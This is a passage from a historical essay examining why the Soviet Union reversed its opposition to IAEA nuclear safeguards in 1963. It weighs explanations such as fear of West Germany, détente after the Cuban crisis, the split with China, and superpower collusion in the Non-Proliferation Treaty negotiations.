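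Several other provisions answered complaints that Emelyanov had made. The agency had to avoid hampering a state's economic or technological development. It could not ask a state to stop building or running a plant without an explicit decision by the Board, which partly met his complaint about the Norwegian reactor. The agency now reviewed a plant's design only to check that inspectors could do their work there, and no longer to judge whether the plant might serve a military purpose.

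The exemptions became simpler and, for the most dangerous materials, looser. A state could now ask to exempt 1 kilogram of plutonium, up from 200 grams. This weakened safeguards only slightly in practice, because amounts between 200 grams and 1 kilogram had never been subject to routine inspection. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, a new formula left the limits unchanged.

The Soviet Union let pass a clause that it might have been expected to oppose. The clause allowed a state to send certain safeguarded material to another country under a different inspection system, if the agency judged that system generally consistent with its own. The obvious candidate was EURATOM, whose system kept IAEA inspectors out of West Germany. The clause did not apply to material supplied through the agency's own projects.

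INFCIRC/66 still had no detailed procedures for plants other than reactors. The Board unanimously added procedures for reprocessing plants in 1966 and for fuel fabrication plants in 1968. Western governments had wanted to develop safeguards for these plants since at least 1963, when Makins endorsed an American suggestion that the agency study how to inspect them. By voting for the reprocessing rules, Moscow agreed to inspection at the most sensitive point in another country's fuel cycle.

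### The Polish and Czechoslovak offer

At the 1966 General Conference, Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to go beyond INFCIRC/66 by accepting IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities if West Germany did the same. Norway also proposed that every state without nuclear weapons put its whole programme under safeguards. According to IAEA records, Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union, Norway and West Germany all spoke at the same sitting of the general debate, so the main states concerned were there to hear the proposals.

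Poland and Czechoslovakia gave up little by making the offer. Their nuclear industries were smaller than West Germany's, and the Soviet practice of taking back spent fuel left them little plutonium to inspect. West Germany already had EURATOM's inspectors and would have had to accept a second set. If it agreed, the Soviet bloc would get international inspection of the country it feared most, and if it refused, Poland and Czechoslovakia could say that West Germany had something to hide.

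Even so, the offer was more than propaganda. Until then, no IAEA inspector had worked in Eastern Europe outside Yugoslavia, and in 1963 Poland had spoken of limiting safeguards to where they were really necessary. Now two Soviet allies were prepared, on one condition, to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. They are unlikely to have made the offer without Moscow's consent. Norway's version was more useful as a general rule because it did not depend on what a single country did, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later took a similar approach.

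### Inspection for others

By 1965 the Soviet Union had almost completely reversed its position on safeguards for other countries. It had stopped attacking safeguards in the General Conference and had voted to extend them to larger reactors and to adopt a new system, INFCIRC/66. Soon afterwards it also voted to cover reprocessing plants. Its position on safeguards in its own territory did not change. INFCIRC/66 still applied only where a state had agreed to it, so the Soviet Union could support every extension without admitting inspectors.

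The Soviet Union was also slow to change its export policy. In his September 1963 speech, Emelyanov said that it had given technical help to 15 countries under its own agreements over the past year, and that the installations built with Soviet help included nine reactors. It had just signed a new agreement with Afghanistan. Three days before he spoke, the United States and Japan had agreed to put American-supplied reactors in Japan under IAEA safeguards, but Emelyanov offered nothing similar. In the same sitting, the Pakistani delegate, Usmani, urged the great powers to supply fuel and plants only through the agency, but neither superpower did so.

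In one modest exception, Finland had obtained enriched uranium through the agency from both the United States and the Soviet Union. Its delegate said in 1963 that applying the agency's safeguards to these supplies had caused no difficulties, though he credited the inspectors' good sense rather than the rules, which he wanted the agency to rewrite completely. Still, it seems that Moscow could accept safeguards on its own material when it chose to supply it through the agency.

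The Soviet Union usually refused inspection of its own plants on the grounds that foreign inspectors might be spies, or that inspecting a country that already had nuclear weapons did nothing to stop their spread. The second reason is a good one, but it did not answer the complaint about unequal treatment, which Moscow itself had often made before 1963. Bhabha was still making that complaint in September, when he told the Conference that India would put its new plutonium plant under safeguards as soon as every other country did the same with theirs.

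The United States and Britain eventually offered to put all their civil plants under safeguards, and France offered some of its own. Moscow held out until June 1982, when Andrei Gromyko told a United Nations special session on disarmament that the Soviet Union was ready to accept IAEA safeguards on certain plants. Gromyko, by then foreign minister, had presented the Soviet answer to the Baruch Plan in 1946. Negotiations began in May 1983, and the agreement came into force on 10 June 1985, 22 years after Emelyanov's vote in the Board.

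## West Germany as the explanation

David Fischer had no doubt that the underlying reason Moscow changed its mind on inspection was Soviet concern about West Germany and its emerging nuclear programme. He wrote that the thaw with Washington and the break with China may also have contributed. Roland Timerbaev was a little more cautious. He told Hooper and Rissanen that several factors had combined and that historians disagreed about their weight, but he thought Germany mattered most because the war had ended less than 20 years earlier.

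Neither man is an ideal witness. Fischer worked in Vienna and cited no Soviet document on this point, while Timerbaev had read Fischer's draft and was speaking more than 40 years after the event. Timerbaev's own book, *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), offers better evidence. It cites the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, in support of the German explanation. It also quotes a foreign policy note that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved in January 1967. The note called for a treaty that would deny nuclear weapons "in any form to West Germany and other nonnuclear countries". This is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared West Germany. It is weaker evidence of why they voted as they did in June 1963, because the note was approved three and a half years later and the quoted passage does not mention inspection.

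### The promise of 1954 and the secret talks

In the 1954 agreements that brought West Germany into NATO, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that the country would not make nuclear weapons on its territory. The promise did not cover weapons that Germans helped make abroad or received from an ally. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, which introduces a collection of declassified American records, describes continuing worry in Washington about whether Adenauer's successors would keep the promise.

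West Germany soon explored the first of these gaps. Timerbaev told Hooper and Rissanen that in 1957 the French and West German defence ministers secretly agreed to build a uranium enrichment plant in France, and even to make nuclear weapons there. France wanted German enrichment expertise, and Italy was a third partner. Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement when he came to power in 1958. Fischer also mentions "half-secret discussions" among French, German and Italian politicians that suggested West Germany and Italy might acquire the bomb.

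Timerbaev said that Moscow knew about the agreement at the time through its own channels. If so, Soviet leaders had good reason to think that the promise of 1954 would not hold. But he had also read a French book about the affair, based on papers that governments released decades later, and he may have confused what Moscow knew then with what he learned afterwards. The timing also fits his argument poorly, because the talks collapsed five years before the Soviet vote and Soviet delegates kept attacking safeguards in between. The affair can explain a lasting suspicion of Bonn, but something else must have turned that suspicion into support for inspectors.

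### The civil programme and the Multilateral Force

One possible explanation for the Soviet turn is the growth of West Germany's nuclear industry. The country's nuclear programme began in 1956 and had cost about $1 billion by the end of 1965. According to Timerbaev, by 1963 or 1964 West Germany wanted not only power stations but also enrichment and reprocessing plants, which could supply material for bombs.

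American officials saw the same risk. In an estimate from June 1963, the month of the Soviet vote, US intelligence analysts found no sign that West Germany planned to make nuclear weapons, but judged that it would reach the "threshold" of being able to do so if it built large power reactors and plants to extract plutonium from their fuel. A year earlier, the US embassy in Bonn had reported that some German leaders kept the possibility "at back of their minds". In May 1963 the White House ordered American intelligence and atomic energy officials to watch for joint nuclear work by France and West Germany, although State Department analysts found no evidence of a secret weapons programme. The Soviet fear is much easier to accept as sincere when even West Germany's closest ally was quietly checking up on it, since Moscow had far less reason to trust Bonn and far less access to its plants.

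The other candidate is the Multilateral Force, the American plan for a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet. By the mid-1960s it had become a proposal for surface ships that would carry Polaris missiles and have crews from several countries. President John F. Kennedy told Andrei Gromyko that the plan was partly meant to make it harder for the Germans to press for nuclear weapons of their own. To Moscow it looked like the first step towards giving the Germans those weapons. The Soviet diplomat Georgi Kornienko argued that physical contact with the weapons would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease".

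Soviet fears about the fleet were exaggerated but had some basis. Formally, the fleet would have given West Germany little new control over nuclear weapons. Quester (1972) pointed out in *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that German sailors could have helped to prevent a launch but could not have ordered one, and that American warheads were already in West Germany under a similar arrangement. But State Department officials sometimes hinted that a joint European body might one day control the fleet without an American veto. Quester also thought that working beside the warheads might make the Germans want real control of them.

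However, IAEA safeguards offered no protection against the Multilateral Force, because inspectors who count the plutonium in a power station cannot stop the United States from putting finished warheads on a ship. The remedy was a treaty banning the transfer of weapons. Moscow's opposition to the fleet shows how strongly it felt about German access to the bomb, but only West Germany's civil nuclear programme gave Moscow a reason to want inspectors.

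### How a stronger IAEA could help

In 1963 West Germany's plants were subject to inspection by EURATOM, whose members all belonged to NATO. The IAEA was the only inspection body with a Soviet member on its Board, and it could employ Soviet citizens as inspectors. West European officials understood this. In November 1964 Francis Perrin, who headed France's atomic energy commission, told his American counterpart Glenn Seaborg that he opposed IAEA safeguards because the inspectors might come from "any country, like Russia".

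The IAEA first needed a safeguards system worth imposing on an industrial country. Before the extensions of 1963 and 1966, its rules did not cover large power stations or reprocessing plants, so West Germany could not have put its most important facilities under them even if it had wanted to. The Soviet Union voted for each extension, which helped remove this excuse for staying outside the system. It could then press for a treaty that obliged West Germany to accept the extended safeguards. Its own plants were exempt, so it had little to lose from this policy even if the chance of success was small.

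None of the evidence from 1963 shows a Soviet official reasoning in this way. The clearest statement came in September 1966, when I. D. Morokhov, who led the Soviet delegation to the IAEA, told Seaborg that West Germany was the Soviet Union's "main concern", according to Seaborg's diary as Timerbaev reports it. He said that if the United States could persuade West Germany to put its reactors under IAEA safeguards, Moscow would arrange the same for Eastern Europe. Poland and Czechoslovakia made their public offer at the General Conference that month. Morokhov was bargaining, so he may have overstated the concern, but a diary entry from 1966 is better evidence than an interview from 2007.

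### Why 1963?

The obvious objection to this explanation is that the rules the Soviet Union voted for in June 1963 did not open any West German plants to IAEA inspection. EURATOM still kept the IAEA out, and the new rules first affected customers such as Japan and India. Fischer concedes that in 1963 it was by no means certain that IAEA inspectors would ever work in West Germany.

His own account of 1958 makes the difficulty worse. He writes that when the United States left inspection to EURATOM, the Soviet Union lost all oversight of the German nuclear industry, and so had no incentive to help build up the IAEA's safeguards. It still had no oversight five years later, when it began to help. The lack of oversight cannot explain both the hostility and the support unless something else had changed.

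Soviet hostility to EURATOM also dated from the 1950s. In July 1956, before the organisation existed, the Soviet government warned that EURATOM would let a vengeful West Germany produce atomic weapons. It proposed an all-European body for peaceful nuclear energy instead, though Timerbaev says officials in Moscow knew the idea had no chance. If fear of West Germany was enough to make Moscow support international inspection, Moscow should have supported it then.

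The best reply is that the danger had become more concrete, because the West German nuclear industry had gone from a plan in 1956 to a growing business by 1963. Attacking EURATOM had not stopped it, and keeping the IAEA weak was doing nothing to restrain West Germany. On this view, Moscow tried obstruction first and turned to inspection when obstruction failed. This is a sensible account of why the policy changed in the 1960s, but it does not explain why it changed in 1963, since West Germany crossed no obvious line that year.

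### The draft treaties of 1965

Two years later Moscow had a chance to ask openly for inspectors in West Germany. On 17 August 1965 the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva its first draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III called only for states to "cooperate in facilitating" the use of IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards on peaceful activities, with "equivalent" meaning EURATOM. George Bunn, a lawyer who negotiated for the United States, explained in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) that the wording was vague because Washington had failed to get its allies to agree on anything firmer. Belgium and the Netherlands supported a treaty, but West Germany and Italy disliked the thought of Soviet inspectors and were not sure they wanted to give up the right to nuclear weapons permanently.

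The Soviet draft of 24 September had no safeguards article. Quester saw this omission as a reason to doubt how much Moscow wanted the treaty to work. He wrote that the Soviet Union had denounced inspection as espionage for so long that it found enthusiasm for it embarrassing.

Timerbaev told Hooper and Rissanen that the omission was tactical. The Russians were "fighting like hell" against the Multilateral Force, which the American draft would have allowed because it banned transferring weapons to individual countries but not to a group of them. Moscow wanted to close that gap first and decided not to "overturn the table" over safeguards.

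A public statement from the time supports the order of priorities that Timerbaev described four decades later. On 3 March 1966 the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, told the conference that his government was willing to consider IAEA safeguards for states without nuclear weapons. He said that if the two sides could settle the articles on transfer, the other problems would not be difficult. The Soviet Union had also just helped to approve INFCIRC/66, so it was hardly indifferent to inspection in general.

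Still, the explanation is not entirely satisfying. Moscow could easily have included a demand for inspectors in West Germany in its first draft, if only to have something to trade. Tsarapkin was also responding to non-aligned delegates who had raised the question, which suggests that the Soviet position was still forming. In 1965, Soviet diplomats probably cared much more about the Multilateral Force than about safeguards, and had not yet worked out what they wanted from Article III. If so, their interest in inspecting German plants grew over time, and perhaps was not a settled aim in 1963.

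### The fight over "equivalent" safeguards

The Multilateral Force faded during 1965 and 1966. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported that West Germany had been pressing less urgently for a share in nuclear "hardware" since the spring of 1965. By December 1966 American and Soviet negotiators had agreed on Articles I and II, which banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". Around the same time the Social Democrats entered the West German government. Their leader, Willy Brandt, became foreign minister and told the American ambassador that Germany did not want nuclear weapons.

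The Soviet Union pressed harder at this point, although it could have relaxed if it had cared only about the fleet. On 17 November 1966 it gave the Americans a draft of Article III that would require every state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The American draft of the same period also made safeguards compulsory but called them only "international", which left room for EURATOM. Soviet negotiators replied that this would let the Germans and their partners inspect themselves.

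Many American officials privately agreed. William Foster, the chief US negotiator, told President Lyndon Johnson in December that the Soviet Union could not accept a system in which America's allies inspected one another, and that he would prefer the IAEA. A White House adviser warned that special treatment for EURATOM would encourage a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom". The Atomic Energy Commission and much of Congress also wanted compulsory IAEA safeguards. The West German, Italian and French governments resisted, as did State Department officials who worried about relations with them.

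At an official meeting in February 1967, West Germany decided to try to avoid a safeguards article in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If that failed, it would ask that the same rules apply to the nuclear powers' civil plants, protect EURATOM, and press for automatic instruments in place of inspectors. German industry feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. American officials preparing for Adenauer's funeral that April wrote in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967) that all of Bonn's problems with the treaty came from its unwillingness to give up "access to atomic military power" forever while Moscow still blocked reunification. This was the Americans' interpretation of German motives, but it was close to what Moscow feared.

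In March 1967 Foster proposed a compromise. The IAEA would check how well other inspection systems worked, and if the two sides could not agree on a method within three years, its own safeguards would apply. West Germany's government rejected this, although Brandt found it acceptable. Moscow wanted the agency's safeguards in force much sooner, and Gromyko pressed the point with the West German ambassador.

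The Soviet Union also pressed for stronger safeguards at the IAEA in Vienna, nearly reversing the roles it and the United States had played in 1960. In April its representative, Georgy Arkadyev, proposed a committee of the Board to make safeguards more effective in preparation for the treaty. The United States called this premature. In September he asked for a resolution declaring the agency ready to police the treaty, and the Americans resisted again because they feared it would upset the talks on Article III. They settled for a statement from the Czechoslovak chairman.

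### A formula from Lake Geneva

Bunn and Timerbaev reached a compromise in unofficial talks in the spring and summer of 1967. The American side already had the idea that EURATOM's inspectors would do the basic work and the IAEA would check it, as an outside auditor checks the work of a company's own bookkeepers. Timerbaev suggested letting states make their safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". The phrase did not mention EURATOM, but it let the EURATOM countries negotiate with the agency as a group. The Soviet team took the principle from the new treaty on a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, so neither side had to accept an idea the other had invented.

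Neither delegation had permission to make the offer, so they agreed that the Americans would report it to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Russians would report it to Moscow as an American one. The archive description in NonProArchive's *Pages 34-36 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023) still calls the text in a secret American message a Soviet compromise proposal. The trick nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow spoke to Gromyko about the "Roschin plan", named after the chief Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roschin, and Gromyko called it the "Foster plan".

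The allies took longer to persuade. On 24 August 1967 the two powers submitted identical drafts of the treaty with Article III left blank, and Moscow told Roschin to blame the delay mainly on West Germany. In November the Americans proposed a softer version of the article to satisfy their allies. It applied safeguards to nuclear material and dropped the reference to facilities. The Soviet delegation protested against this change but then accepted it. In December Johnson wrote to the West German chancellor urging him to agree, and on 18 January 1968 the two powers presented the full treaty.

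### What Moscow settled for

The final article required every member without nuclear weapons to conclude an agreement with the IAEA covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It allowed 18 months, half the time the Americans had proposed. Moscow had wanted IAEA inspection to replace EURATOM's but did not get it, and the text left the division of work between the two agencies for later talks. Quester noted in 1972 that the question was still unsettled.

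According to Timerbaev, Moscow accepted these terms because Soviet officials expected the agency to check EURATOM's reports and instruments, which they thought would be enough to detect a leak of material. They also believed that France, Belgium and the Netherlands did not want a German bomb either and would watch their partner. This reasoning suggests that Moscow cared more about knowing what was happening to German plutonium than about who counted it.

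It also removes much of the suspicion that Moscow only wanted to embarrass Bonn. Quester thought some of the Soviet stubbornness over the IAEA was propaganda, since the East German regime depended on discrediting West Germany. The order to blame Bonn for the delay in August 1967 suggests he was partly right. But if Moscow had wanted only a grievance, it would have kept the quarrel going. Instead, a Soviet diplomat supplied the wording that let West Germany sign without giving up EURATOM, and his superiors approved it.

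The Soviet Union had other targets besides West Germany. Timerbaev said bluntly that the treaty was aimed at Germany and Japan. In 1966 the Soviet Foreign Ministry listed ten countries that might soon start making nuclear weapons. It called West Germany especially dangerous, but the list also included India, Israel, Sweden and even Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally. A universal rule was easier to defend than one that singled out West Germany, and it could be used against the other countries too.

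The German explanation is therefore strongest for 1966 to 1968, when Soviet officials named West Germany as their main concern and delayed a treaty they badly wanted in order to get IAEA inspection there. Timerbaev writes that Western insistence on "equivalent" safeguards pushed Moscow into campaigning for international inspection in all states without nuclear weapons. That insistence helps explain why the Soviet Union became such an active supporter of safeguards, but it became public only with the American draft of August 1965, when the Soviet Union had already been voting for safeguards for two years.

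## Détente, China and a shared superpower interest as explanations

Vassily Emelyanov was still denouncing safeguards in public on 19 September 1962, but on 20 June 1963 he voted to extend them. The Cuban missile crisis began about four weeks after his speech and changed how the two superpowers dealt with each other on nuclear matters. West Germany did nothing in the nine months between the speech and the vote that would explain the change in his position.

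### Détente after the Cuban crisis

According to Fischer, Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French nuclear official who recorded Emelyanov's surprising explanation of his vote, attributed the Soviet change mainly to détente, the easing of tension that followed the crisis and led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

This view makes most sense given how little Moscow had previously gained from the agency. Fischer writes that by 1961 the Soviet Union seemed to have decided that the IAEA was of little use except as a place to side with the more radical developing countries. Helping an American project in Vienna would then have lost it friends and gained it nothing. After October 1962 both governments wanted agreements that would make nuclear war less likely, and safeguards were an easy place to start because Washington had wanted them for years and Soviet plants would stay exempt.

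The dates also fit this explanation. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. On 20 June, the day of the Board's vote, American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva signed the agreement to set up a hotline between their capitals. There is no sign that anyone planned the two events together, but a government making one agreement with its rival had less reason to obstruct another.

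The mood in Vienna had started to improve before the Cuban missile crisis, though. The Polish delegate remarked on it in September 1962, and Fischer says only that the Board's debates became less confrontational in 1962 and 1963. The crisis may have sped up an improvement that was already under way.

### Seaborg's tour of Soviet atomic sites

Atomic officials took part in the wider thaw. In May 1963 Glenn Seaborg spent eleven days in the Soviet Union with nine officials and scientists from his Atomic Energy Commission and a diplomat from the US embassy. They visited 14 sites, ten of them large scientific installations, mostly around Moscow and Leningrad but also in cities such as Kharkov and Voronezh. On 21 May Seaborg and Andronik Petrosyants, who chaired the Soviet committee for civil atomic energy, signed the *United States-Soviet Union Memorandum on Cooperation in the Field of Atomic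 Energy* (1963). It set out a programme of reciprocal exchanges for 1963 to 1965.

Petrosyants made the return visit that November. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Report on Soviet Scientists Visit to United States Atomic Energy Installations* (1964) shows that the hosts took care to keep the exchange equal. They took the Soviet scientists only to unclassified sites and turned down a request to see the Santa Susana laboratory, partly because the Soviets had shown Seaborg no comparable work. The visit nearly fell through because Soviet authorities had arrested Frederick Barghoorn, a Yale professor. They released him on 16 November, and the delegation landed in New York the same day. Petrosyants remarked to his hosts on how international affairs see-sawed.

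These visits suggest that Moscow was willing to admit Americans to its atomic laboratories when it chose the guests and the sites, and when its own scientists got an equal visit in return. IAEA inspectors would have come by right and offered nothing in exchange. This difference helps explain why Moscow welcomed Seaborg in 1963 but kept the agency's inspectors out until the 1980s.

It is harder to say whether the exchange agreement had anything to do with the vote in Vienna a month later. The two countries had signed a similar memorandum on 24 November 1959, and Emelyanov signed it for the Soviet Union. Ten months later he told the General Conference that safeguards were a yoke. A supporter of Goldschmidt's view could fairly answer that the earlier thaw had collapsed in between, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. But that would mean the overall state of relations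 mattered much more than any agreement between atomic scientists.

### The vote came before the treaty

The day after the Board's vote, Kennedy met his senior advisers in the Cabinet Room to prepare for the test ban talks. Seaborg (1963) recorded in his *Office Diary* that Kennedy asked whether the United States and Britain had an agreed paper on the need for on-site inspections, and that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, replied that the US government had not yet agreed on one even internally. Seaborg then told the meeting about the "very significant and important" Soviet vote in Vienna, and said that it reversed a very strong position against safeguards.

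Seaborg's diary mentions no response. If the vote had been part of a wider bargain, some of the people in that room would have expected it, and nothing in his account suggests that they did. It looks more like a decision Moscow made on its own.

Nobody knew at that point whether there would be a treaty or what it would cover. Khrushchev did not publicly accept the idea of a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water until 2 July. Kennedy was still trying to persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 23 July, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, and the three governments signed on 5 August. The treaty therefore cannot have caused the Soviet vote, although the same thaw may have produced both.

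The treaty left out underground tests largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections inside the Soviet Union to check for them. Moscow took two steps towards the West that summer without having to admit an inspector for either.

The main weakness of Goldschmidt's explanation is that it is so general. It explains why Moscow would want to please Washington, but not why it chose safeguards or kept supporting them. One friendly vote would have been enough for a gesture. By 1967 Soviet diplomats in Vienna were pressing for stronger inspection while the Americans, by then at war in Vietnam, asked them to slow down, so Moscow cannot have been doing that to please Washington. Détente could have made it easier for Soviet officials to change course in 1963, but they must also have come to want inspection for reasons of their own.

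### What the Soviet Union gave China

Regret over China is one such reason. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China, then its largest ally, to build a nuclear bomb, and the two countries later became enemies. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader at the time, said in memoirs quoted by Fischer that before the break Moscow had given the Chinese "almost everything they asked for". Soviet experts worked alongside the Chinese engineers who were building the bomb, and Chinese scientists trained in Soviet laboratories. Moscow had even packed a prototype bomb for China before it cancelled the shipment.

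Fischer warns that Khrushchev was "not always a reliable witness". Khrushchev dictated his memoirs after his colleagues removed him from power in 1964, and he had an obvious interest in making himself look generous and the Chinese ungrateful. His claim to have kept no secrets from them also fits poorly with his decision to withhold the bomb. But the central event is probably true, because the Chinese government told much the same story at a time when it agreed with Moscow on very little. In August 1963 it complained publicly that Moscow had promised it a sample bomb in 1957 and refused to deliver it in June 1959.

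Fischer thinks Soviet leaders must have become bitterly aware that they had helped China create an arsenal that would partly be aimed at them. In the introduction to his book, Timerbaev writes more broadly that industrial states, including both superpowers, spread atomic technology for political and strategic ends, and that almost 20 years passed before most people saw the danger. Soviet aid to China was the clearest example on the Soviet side.

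Moscow could have learned from its experience with China why international inspection was useful. Its own way of policing exports worked only while relations were good, and China had shown how quickly an ally could turn hostile. An international inspector would still have a right to visit after the supplier and the customer had fallen out.

### Why the lesson took three years

Moscow refused to give China the bomb in 1959 and withdrew its specialists from the country in the summer of 1960. If it learned a lesson about safeguards from China, it had learned it by then. Yet Emelyanov led the Soviet attack on INFCIRC/26 that September and continued it for another two years.

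The delay could have been political. Until 1963 the two communist parties kept much of their quarrel out of public view, and many in Moscow still hoped to repair the alliance. Voting with the Americans on safeguards would have given Beijing more evidence for its charge that Khrushchev was selling out to the West. By June 1963 there was little of the alliance left to protect. The Chinese party sent Moscow a long letter attacking its whole foreign policy on 14 June, six days before the Board's vote, and talks between the two parties failed in July. If so, Soviet officials learned the lesson early but could act on it only when the alliance could no longer be saved.

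This is plausible, though no Soviet document from 1963 seems to connect China with safeguards. Safeguards also do not match the lesson of China very well. The Soviet Union had knowingly helped a weapons programme and had not been deceived about the purpose of a civil reactor. China was not a member of the IAEA, so the agency's votes could not affect it. Its first bomb, tested in October 1964, used enriched uranium, and the rules that the Board extended in 1963 had no procedures for enrichment plants. The lesson that best fits the Chinese case is not to help allies build bombs, and Moscow had already acted on that in 1959.

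If Soviet leaders learned from China that any customer might turn hostile, they should have started by requiring IAEA inspection of their own customers. They went on supplying those customers without it, so China seems a weak explanation for the vote itself. It probably did more to convince Soviet leaders that the spread of nuclear weapons could hurt them as well as the West.

The Americans hoped that Moscow would help them stop China's nuclear weapons programme. At a meeting on 21 June 1963, Kennedy asked how the negotiators should handle the subject of China. According to Seaborg, William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, said that if Washington could get together with Moscow, the Chinese could be dealt with, even if it took "an accidental drop" on their facilities. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, agreed that the Russians might insist that the Chinese stop their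 weapons programme. Averell Harriman raised the problem in Moscow in July, but Khrushchev showed little interest. Khrushchev may still have been worried, since joining the Americans against another communist state would have been an enormous step. But his response suggests that in the summer of 1963 Moscow did not yet see the Chinese bomb as a problem for the superpowers to solve together.

### The argument that the superpowers colluded

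The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that the superpowers eventually came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a shared problem. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), they used game theory, the mathematical study of how each side's best choice depends on what the others do, to explain why the Non-Proliferation Treaty exists and why most states obey it.

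Scholars had usually described the treaty either as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civil nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament, or as a cartel, in which the states that had the bomb forced everyone else to go without. Many developing countries complained of roughly the latter. Coe and Vaynman think each account is incomplete without the other.

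Their reasoning starts with the states that had no nuclear weapons. Most of them preferred a world where few countries had the bomb to one where they and all their neighbours had it. They would comply willingly only if they expected their rivals to comply too. A few states wanted the bomb whatever others did. If those few went ahead, their neighbours would have less reason to hold back, and the arrangement could fail.

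Somebody therefore had to stop the few. A superpower could do this by cutting off aid, threatening to withdraw protection or, in extreme cases, using force, but all of these were burdensome, particularly against a friend. Suppose 20 states could build a bomb and stopping each one took one unit of effort. Stopping all 20 might be too much. But if 16 of them would hold back as long as someone stopped the other four, the task would take only four units, or two for each of two superpowers sharing it equally. The superpowers could manage this coercion only because most states complied willingly, which those states did only because someone was coercing the rest.

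The superpowers had reason to work together because they could share the burden and because each feared being exploited if it acted alone. If Washington put pressure on an ally while Moscow did nothing, Moscow could offer that ally help and perhaps win it over. Moscow could also arm its own allies while the United States held back. Each superpower could therefore enforce the rule safely only if it trusted the other to do the same.

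The last step explains why the superpowers did not do this sooner. At first each saw advantages in letting certain allies acquire nuclear weapons, or in helping them do so. Then France tested a bomb in 1960 and became an increasingly difficult member of NATO, while China broke with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman argue that dealing with such "newly obstreperous" allies persuaded both superpowers that the spread of nuclear weapons damaged their alliances, and made them more willing to bear the burden of preventing it.

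Unlike the others, this explanation treats China and France as two halves of one pattern, and it offers a lasting reason for both superpowers to support inspection, which détente alone does not. American leaders were certainly alarmed about the spread of nuclear weapons in general. Kennedy spoke of the possibility of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the mid-1970s.

### How they tested it

Coe and Vaynman looked for collusion in the negotiation and enforcement of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also built a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and found that it supported their predictions. Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced four reviews of their work alongside other research on nuclear weapons. The reviewers describe evidence that the superpowers responded together to suspicious nuclear activity, pressed other states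 to accept the treaty, and did not try to help or reassure states that wanted the bomb.

The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, one of the reviewers, explains that Coe and Vaynman used the term "collusion" rather than "cooperation" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states.

Timerbaev's account of the 1966 talks shows that the United States was willing to make an agreement with the Soviet Union that would bind its own allies. In July Washington told Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, to try out a draft ban on transferring nuclear weapons with the Soviet negotiator Alexei Roschin. Fisher was to do this "on a personal basis", so that nothing the two men said would commit either government. In September Walt Rostow, who had replaced Bundy as national security adviser, recommended settling the matter with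 the Russians first and convincing the European allies afterwards.

Both sides remained wary in the same talks. The American draft still did not cover transfers to groups of states. Washington told Fisher that if Roschin asked about the gap, he should say only that he was looking for simpler wording. Roschin noticed the gap and said the text could not serve as a basis for negotiation.

A later episode fits the argument better. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States it had found evidence that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The United States and its allies used their influence to put pressure on South Africa, and no test took place.

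### What critics reply

Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article for Maddux's forum, accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had settled the treaty's first article, but he disagrees about why. In his view, French and Chinese disobedience had some influence, but the decisive change was the Soviet Union catching up with the United States in strategic weapons. While American cities were safe from attack, Washington could safely strengthen NATO by sharing nuclear weapons with its members. Once Soviet missiles could reach those cities, a war that an ally started might destroy the United States too. Both superpowers then needed to make Europe more stable, chiefly by keeping nuclear weapons away from West Germany.

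Nuti calls this condition "strategic parity and mutual vulnerability", but parity came too late to explain the events of 1963, when the United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Vulnerability explains them better, because the Soviet Union did not need to match the American arsenal to make a nuclear war unacceptable, as both governments had just seen in the Cuban crisis.

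He also sees China's role differently, writing that the worse things became in Asia, the more the Kremlin felt it had to stabilise Europe. If so, the quarrel with China affected Soviet policy more by making Moscow's old worry about West Germany urgent than by teaching it about safeguards, since Moscow could not risk serious trouble on both sides at once. This would help explain why a fear that went back to the 1950s produced a new policy in the 1960s.

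Nuti's other criticism concerns enforcement, and he cites Balazs Szalontai's research on Soviet policy towards India. In the late 1960s India's criticism of the treaty irritated Moscow because it might encourage West Germany to resist as well. One Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India could help to balance China.

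The United States made similar exceptions. Work by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, also discussed in the forum, shows that Washington tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building bombs. When that failed, it settled for persuading them not to test or openly declare their weapons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington wanted Pakistan's help. Another reviewer, Hal Brands, quotes the American defence secretary Harold Brown as saying of the objection to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

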